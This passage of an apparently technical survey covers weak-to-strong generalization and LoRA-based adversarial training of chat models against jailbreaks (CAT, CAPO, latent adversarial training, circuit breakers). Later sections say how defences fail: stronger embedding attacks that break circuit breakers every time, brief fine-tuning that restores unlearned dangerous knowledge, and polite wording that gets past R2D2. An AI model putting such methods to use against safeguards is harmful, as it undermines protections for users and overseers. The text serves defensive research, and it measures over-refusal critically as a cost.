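Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task they trained three models:

1. A small model learns from half of the data with correct labels. This is the teacher, and it then labels the other half.
2. A large model learns from the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. A second copy of the large model learns from correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

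They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it would have if trained on correct labels. In a small image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, which is 56.6% accurate on ImageNet, to label images for two larger networks. They trained only a linear classifier on each network's frozen features. With a ViT-B/8, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 41.5%. With a ResNet-50, the student reached 60.7% and the ceiling was 63.7%, so the PGR was about 58%. The less accurate student has the higher PGR, so the measure is unsuitable for choosing between models.

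The language-model results varied a great deal by task:

| Task | PGR with plain tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
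| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Case D also occurred in the chess experiment, where some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved before any tuning. PGR can't be used to detect this, because the student's earlier score isn't in the formula. In the invented case D, a ceiling of 80% would give a PGR of 40%, even though tuning had lowered the student's score by 7 points.

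### Letting the student disagree

A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the language tasks, where stopping training at the point of best true accuracy would have given a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but a real user has no correct labels with which to find that point.

Their confidence loss reduces the copying by mixing the student's own answer into the target:

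L = (1 − α) · CE(teacher's label, student) + α · CE(student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1, student)

Suppose the correct answer is "no", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70% while the student gives it 20%. Plain tuning pulls the student towards 70%. With α = 0.75, the target instead gives a weight of 0.75 to the student's own answer, rounded to 0, and 0.25 to the teacher's. The target is then 0.25 × 70% = 17.5%, so the student moves slightly further from its teacher. The rounding cutoff is chosen so that half of each batch counts as "yes", and α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training.

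With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, probably because it reinforces whatever the student already predicts. If the correct answer had been "yes", the same target would have kept the student wrong.

Burns and colleagues also tried training the classifier first, LoRA at various ranks, and a running average of the weights during training, all ideas from the work on robust fine-tuning. None improved on plain fine-tuning. These were preliminary tests without careful tuning. They also measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, whereas the evidence for such methods in vision comes mainly from tests on shifted data and of abilities outside that task.

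Another result suggests that a student can learn more from weak labels than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features averaged 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 78% on the model's features after tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for tuning the whole model on correct labels. Tuning on weak labels made the relevant information easier to extract from the features.

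### What the teacher supplies and what pretraining supplies

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proposes that a student can outperform its teacher because the two know different things. One example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both knowledge of the language and logical reasoning. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but specific to that language, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks. A small teacher can teach the language to a large student that may already have learned to reason during pretraining.

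In the mathematical version, the correct output for an input x is

y = σₑ(x·βₑ) + σₕ(x·βₕ)

The directions βₑ and βₕ stand for the easy and the hard skill. A skill is easy if its function σ(z) rises or falls with z on average, because the first step of gradient descent can then detect it. For example, when z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of z·σ(z) is 1 for σₑ(z) = z. For σₕ(z) = z² − 1 the average is 0, because the contributions from positive and negative z cancel out.

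The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step, after which its weights contain βₑ but essentially nothing of βₕ. The student starts with βₕ already in its weights. Moniri and Hassani prove that one step on the teacher's labels adds βₑ to the student's weights and leaves βₕ in place. They also warn, in a remark outside the theorem, that excessive training on those labels can make the student forget βₕ. The theorem covers only a single step and does not prove that the student's error is lower than the teacher's.

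A simpler invented example shows how the forgetting could happen. Let e and h be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct output be e + h. The teacher outputs e, so its mean squared error is 1. The student outputs a·e + b·h and starts from a = 0 and b = 1, which also gives an error of 1. Training on the teacher's labels minimises (a − 1)² + b², while the student's true error is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)².

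| Point in training | a | b | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Halfway through training, the student is better than both its teacher and the original student, but by the end it has become a copy of the teacher. The remedies from earlier sections work here too. Averaging the final and original weights at α = 0.5 gives the halfway model, and freezing b while training a would bring the error to zero. In a real network, though, nobody knows in advance which weights hold the skill worth keeping.

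A student can also outperform its teacher without any extra knowledge. Moniri and Hassani analyse this in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, a student of the same kind can't do better. A student's lead over its teacher therefore doesn't prove that pretraining caused it.

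### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiment, the teacher labelled data similar to its own training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a teacher that labelled unfamiliar data. They trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures and had it label corrupted ones to train a ResNet-50 student. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 corruption types.

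The count of 11 is uncertain because it comes from results averaged over two versions of the experiment. The student fell below its teacher on 6 corruptions in one version and 14 in the other. Two of the 11 cases are also doubtful. For spatter, the average PGR is within a tenth of a point of zero. For fog, the printed PGR is −2.75%, but the printed accuracies put the student slightly ahead. The clearest failure is glass blur, where in one version AlexNet scored 9.6% and its student 7.8%, although the student could reach 31.8% with correct labels.

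Their remedy, RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), uses several supervisors and learns how much to trust each. In the image experiments, the pretrained network stays frozen and only a linear classifier on top of it learns:

1. Find the images on which all supervisors agree, and train the classifier on these alone, with equal weights for all supervisors.
2. Continue with all the images, and after each batch adjust both the classifier and the supervisors' weights.

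With fᵢ as supervisor i's prediction, the loss is

L = CE( Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(x), student ), with Σᵢ θᵢ = 1

For a fixed student, this equals Σᵢ θᵢCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the average cross-entropy between supervisor i's labels and the student's predictions. Lowering the loss shifts weight towards the supervisors that agree most with the student. Suppose the student is 80% sure that a photograph shows a zebra rather than a horse, and three supervisors give "zebra" 90%, 60% and 20%. Their cross-entropies are 0.36, 0.78 and 1.33, so the first gains weight. If the weights move from one third each to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined label's probability for "zebra" rises from 57% to 74%.

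This helps only if agreement among supervisors is a sign of accuracy. The theoretical argument for RAVEN assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction usually resembles that of the best one. If most of them made the same mistake, the student would learn it in the first stage and then give more weight to the supervisors that share it. In the experiments, the most accurate supervisor usually did get the highest weight, even though the method uses no correct labels to find it.

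The main image tests used a ViT-B/8 student and AlexNet supervisors that differed only in their random seeds. For the first three datasets, the supervisors trained on images from different cameras, hospitals or years than the images they labeled.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three with equal weights | RAVEN, three | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
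| iWildCam (wildlife) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW (satellite) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves the PGR on the three shifted datasets by 55% over equal weights, from about 10% to 16%. Accuracy rises by 2.3 points on average. Jeon and colleagues also added RAVEN's two parts one at a time. Starting with the images on which all supervisors agree added about 0.8 points, and the learned weights added the other 1.5. Using three supervisors instead of one had already added 2.9 points, so the learned weights account for a little under a third of the total gain. Even with RAVEN, the students remain far below what they could achieve with correct labels.

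RAVEN also worked on text. In a test on product reviews from unfamiliar customers, a 7-billion-parameter language model learned from three models with half a billion parameters each. The supervisors averaged 66.3%, the student reached 67.7% with one supervisor and 70.2% with RAVEN, and the ceiling was 70.8%. The PGR was 86%, compared with 16% on iWildCam, although the student's gain over its supervisors was smaller, at 3.8 points compared with 9.0 on iWildCam.

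Giving each supervisor one weight for all images is crude, since a supervisor that is reliable overall can still be wrong about particular images. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each image, but these worked less well, apparently because they are harder to optimise. *Trust Functions* (2026) also explores learning when to trust a weak teacher.

### Does robustness itself pass from weak to strong?

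RAVEN's students were tuned and tested on the same kind of shifted data, so those results don't show whether a teacher's robustness carries over to a student that has had no robustness training. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Generalizing Trust*, using a language model with 14 million parameters to teach one with 410 million. They measured robustness to distribution shift on film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, and adversarial robustness on texts altered to cause errors, drawn from six language tasks.

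Robustness training meant adding random noise to the word embeddings in the first case and including altered texts in the second. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied it to neither model, to the teacher only, or to both, and checked whether the student ended up more robust than its teacher:

| Robustness training | Rewritten sentences | Adversarially altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Yes | Yes |
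| Teacher only | Yes | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the best test of transfer. On rewritten sentences, the teacher scored 72% and its student 75%. On adversarially altered texts, robustness training raised the teacher's score from 71% to 78%. Its student stayed below 78% but was more robust than one taught by an ordinary teacher, so some adversarial robustness passed to the larger model, as in case A.

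The "yes" for both models on altered texts is harder to interpret, because the student in that case had its own robustness training. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test a robustly trained student with an ordinary teacher, which they would have needed to find out what the robust teacher added. The altered texts came from a ready-made collection, and an attack aimed at the student itself would probably do more damage. The experiment also did not measure what the student forgot outside the tuning tasks.

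The result on altered texts also depended on the teacher's size. With a 70-million-parameter teacher, the student no longer outperformed the teacher, even when both had robustness training. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a more capable teacher changes how robustness transfers, but they did not test why. In image models, Lee and Chung traced some failures of strong robust teachers to excessive certainty. Measuring the certainty of these language-model teachers would show whether the same explanation could apply.

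## Robustness training of language models with low-rank updates

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get a harmful answer by rewording or manipulating the prompt. Further training can make a model harder to manipulate but also less useful, as happens with CLIP. Three methods from 2024 address this much as the image-encoder methods do. They train the model to resist harmful or manipulated prompts, usually through LoRA's small added matrices, and use a second loss on ordinary text to preserve its other behaviour.

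### A loss with two parts

Let x be a harmful request, c a safe reply and r a harmful one. Let u be an ordinary prompt with the reply v. The loss is then

L = D(x + δ; c, r) + λ · R(u)

The perturbation δ makes the harmful reply more likely, and the defence term D is low if the model still prefers the safe one. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the second term as retaining the pretrained model's usefulness. This second term has three versions. In them, P and h are the tuned model's probabilities and hidden states (the vectors it computes between layers), and P₀ and h₀ are those of the frozen original.

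| Retention term R(u) | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| −log P(v \| u) | The ability to produce replies like those in the dataset |
| KL( P₀(·\|u) ‖ P(·\|u) ) | The original's predictions on ordinary prompts |
| ‖h(u) − h₀(u)‖ | The original's hidden states on ordinary text |

The first version is plain training, which doesn't use the frozen original. If the original gives the dataset's next word a probability of 10%, the unchanged model has a loss of 2.3 on that word, which plain training reduces by changing the model. The KL term is zero because the unchanged model still matches the original.

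The defence term covers only the kinds of harm and perturbation that occur in training, and the retention term covers only texts similar to u. Both terms can miss harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process". The model may learn to refuse these as well, which is called over-refusal.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Finding a harmful wording is slow because text can't change in small steps. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs these embeddings instead of the text, which makes PGD possible. Its method, CAT, takes ten steps towards the harmful reply and moves each embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared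 with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that attacks with real text.

The CAT loss is

L = −½ · log P(c | x + δ) + ½ · log P(r | x + δ) − log P(v | u)

Xhonneux and colleagues train only the LoRA matrices in all linear layers, using seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They chose LoRA to save computation and didn't compare it with full fine-tuning, so their results don't show that the low rank itself preserves the model's abilities.

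The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. In early tests it dominated training, and some models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues flatten it below a threshold. Their printed formula instead flattens the loss above the threshold, probably by mistake, so the text is the safer guide for reimplementing CAT.

A second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary text and uses the frozen original:

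h = log[ P(c | x + δ) / P₀(c | x) ] − log[ P(r | x + δ) / P₀(r | x) ], L = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the probability ratio of the safe reply to the harmful one is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value in the original model without an attack. Increasing h further raises the loss again, which limits over-training. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this loss also keeps the model close to the original. But h depends only on the ratio between two replies to a harmful prompt, so halving both probabilities would leave the loss unchanged, and the loss does not include ordinary prompts.

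This table gives some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The last column averages the results for three kinds of attack.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 15.8% |
| with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% |
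| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 80.8% |
| with CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 31.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 74.2% |
| with CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5.0% |
| R2D2 (trained from Mistral's base model) | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 20.0% |

The paper's table labels the tuned Zephyr model "CAPO", but the text and training settings indicate CAT. One attack's success rate against R2D2 is also 40% in the text but 60% in the table. Using the 40% figure would lower R2D2's average to 13.3%.

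CAT helps against all three attacks on Zephyr, but not on every model. An attack in which another language model rewords the request still succeeds 77.5% of the time against Mistral, and its 40% success rate against Phi-3-mini is unchanged. The tests used only 40 harmful prompts, so a measured success rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

The perturbations seem essential here. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained two models with CAPO's loss but no attacks, the success rate of the one attack they tested changed by only 2.5 percentage points, falling for one model and rising for the other.

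### Perturbing hidden states

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb deeper layers of the network, where they expect the representations to be more abstract. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states at four layers, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the prompt positions. In their main experiments, they combine LAT with embedding perturbations and with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer safe replies without any attack.

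Their defence term is

D = −log P(c | perturbed x) − log( 1 − P(r | perturbed x) )

The second part differs from CAT's in how strongly it pushes log P(r) down. In CAT, the push has constant strength until the threshold. Here its strength is P(r)/(1 − P(r)), so it fades as the harmful reply becomes less likely, from 1 at a probability of 50% to about 0.01 at 1%. This looks safer for the model's usefulness, but Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same term and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. Neither paper explains the difference.

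The retention term is plain training on ordinary conversations for Llama-2 and the KL divergence from the frozen original model for Llama-3. Sheshadri's group found that the KL term generally worked better. They don't specify whether these runs changed all the weights or only LoRA matrices. In their experiments on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), they used rank-64 LoRA with one method and changed full weight matrices with another.

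Llama-3-8B gave these results, with attack success averaged over direct requests and five attacks:

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Refusal training with both kinds of perturbation | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% |

Refusal training alone brings about three quarters of the improvement with no measurable loss of capability. Adding the perturbations stops most of the remaining successful attacks but lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The Llama-3 experiments don't include a version with only embedding perturbations, so they can't show how much the hidden-state perturbations add.

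On Llama-2, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but its measured GPU time was only about 36 times lower.

The attack success rates also depend heavily on the grader that judges the replies. Sheshadri and colleagues used one automatic grader for their main results and repeated the analysis with another. For the original Llama-3, switching to the second grader raised the average success rate from 19.6% to 42.7%, and the rate for one attack from 8.9% to 54.0%. The ranking of the methods stayed similar, but success rates from different papers can't be compared unless the papers used the same grader.

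### Rerouting harmful representations

The third method generates no attacks during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that the hidden states behind a harmful reply are much the same whichever attack produced it. Their method, representation rerouting (better known as circuit breakers), changes those states so that the model can't continue the reply.

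Training changes only LoRA matrices. With s as a harmful text and u as an ordinary one, the two losses are

L_harm = max( 0, cos( h(s), h₀(s) ) ), L_retain = ‖h(u) − h₀(u)‖

Suppose the original model's hidden state for a harmful text is (3, 4). If training moves the state to (4, −3), its cosine with the original state is 0, and so is the loss. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), would lower the cosine to −1 but leave the loss at 0, so the loss doesn't push it there. The loss also doesn't require the new state to have any particular meaning, so the model may produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal.

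The second loss resembles FARE's penalty but applies to ordinary text instead of attacked inputs. Its weight rises from zero until the two losses have equal weight at the end of training. The low initial weight does little harm because the tuned model starts out identical to the original.

The ordinary texts include XSTest, a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals. Training on it should reduce over-refusal, but it also means a good score on XSTest would not be independent evidence of low over-refusal. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues add examples of proper refusals so that training doesn't damage the model's ability to refuse.

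The average in the last column covers nine attacks and one test without an attack.

| Model | MT-Bench | Average of standard benchmarks | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.60 | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| R2D2 | 6.00 | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B with rerouting | 7.53 | 65.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.05 | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 8.00 | 68.3% | 3.8% |

Rerouting lowers MT-Bench scores by less than 0.1, whereas CAT lowers them by 0.75 to 1.8 in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of Mistral and different attacks.

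### What benchmarks miss

Zero-shot accuracy on other datasets shows fairly directly what CLIP has lost. No single test does the same for a language model, and a standard benchmark can miss a serious loss. For example, R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr-type models in the first table, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues traced this to the format of the tests. MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal use. R2D2 had learned to refuse mainly when the template was present. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original Zephyr refused none.

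Whether R2D2 refuses a request also depends on the wording. The harmful requests in training are mostly commands, so R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of the harmful ones for their main test of over-refusal.

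Even two tests of refusal can disagree:

| Model tuned with CAT | Harmless commands refused | MMLU questions refused, with template |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 35% | 0.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 1% | 3.8% |

Phi-3-mini looks much worse on the first test and much better on the second. The 1% can't be exact, because one refusal in 40 would be 2.5%, but rounding doesn't explain the reversal. A fair test of over-refusal needs several kinds of harmless requests, in the format that users will see.

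### No agreed attack budget

Text has no accepted equivalent of an image budget such as 2/255. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives two reasons why the framework from vision is hard to transfer to text. Tokens are discrete, and a language model produces its reply one token at a time, so each token affects the ones that follow.

The limit ε in CAT applies only during training and doesn't restrict real attackers. It is a small fraction of the typical embedding's length, for example 0.05 for Mistral. Two embeddings of typical length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, so swapping one word for the other is a change 28 times larger than Mistral's training allowed. A perturbed embedding also doesn't generally match any real token, as *MixAT* (2025) points out. Experiments show that CAT helps against real text, but for these reasons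 its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

Xhonneux and colleagues support the finding with a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to one text attack, but the reported significance level implies a sample of only four models. The size of ε is also uncertain for two of their models, since the text gives 0.1 and the list of settings gives 0.3.

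Later work tries to narrow the gap between embeddings and text. *MixAT* adds some real-text attacks to CAT's training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves on CAT at a comparable running time. The same paper cites evidence that training against added text of one length can protect against added text that is quadratically longer. Length could therefore serve as a budget for attacks that add text, though not for those that reword it.

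### Do the gains last?

Without an agreed attack budget, a low success rate may only mean that the attack was too weak. In the original tests of circuit breakers, an attack on the embeddings succeeded on 15.7% of prompts for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used a stronger version of the attack and succeeded every time. They call such attacks unrealistic for proprietary models because they require access to the model's internals. But they are a practical concern for Mistral and Llama-3, which anyone can download.

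CAT and CAPO have a similar limitation. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound on embedding perturbations, the attack broke all their models. They treat this as a sanity check, much like checking that a large enough change to an image defeats any classifier.

Further training can also undo a defence. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on models that had unlearned potentially dangerous knowledge. They trained each model repeatedly on two examples of the removed material, for up to 20 steps. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had unlearned without LAT and 59.9% in models that had unlearned with it. Even with LAT, much of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights.

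The training recipes may not carry over unchanged to newer models either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplemented circuit breakers with rank-16 LoRA in layers 0 to 20. It used 500 training steps because preliminary tests showed that its models needed longer training than the original paper claimed. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) considers a low-rank update that acts directly on the hidden states instead of on the weights. This suits LAT, whose attacks also act on hidden states.

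### Robust BERT teachers

These methods train the large model directly. In an earlier study, *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to use distillation to pass robustness from a large language model to a small one. They used BERT, which has 110 million parameters, to teach a student with 6.4 million. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attack replaced words in the reviews.

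| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| BERT, adversarial fine-tuning | 92.1% | 21.3% |
| Student of the ordinary BERT | 89.0% | 7.1% |
| Student of the adversarially tuned BERT | 87.5% | 7.3% |
| Student of the ordinary BERT, then adversarial fine-tuning | 73.4% | 22.0% |

The teacher's extra 8.9 points of robustness gave the student only 0.2 points. Adding the attacked reviews from the teacher's training raised the student's robustness only to 7.9%. The last row shows that the student could become more robust only through its own adversarial training, which lowered its clean accuracy by 15.6 points.

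The distillation recipe may partly explain the poor result. The attacked reviews had been generated to fool the teacher, whereas ARD generates new attacks against the student throughout training. In Vaishnavi and colleagues' tests, student image models that copied a robust teacher's predictions on clean images also gained little robustness.

Guo and colleagues' solution was to search for a better student architecture. The best one they found, with 24 million parameters, reached 45.8% accuracy under attack and 84.1% on clean reviews. The search rewarded accuracy under the same type of attack they used in the final test, so the student may do worse against other types.

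Some robustness did pass to the student in Pawelczyk and colleagues' newer experiment, but that student was much larger than its teacher, whereas the BERT student was much smaller. The student's capacity may therefore explain part of the difference in results.
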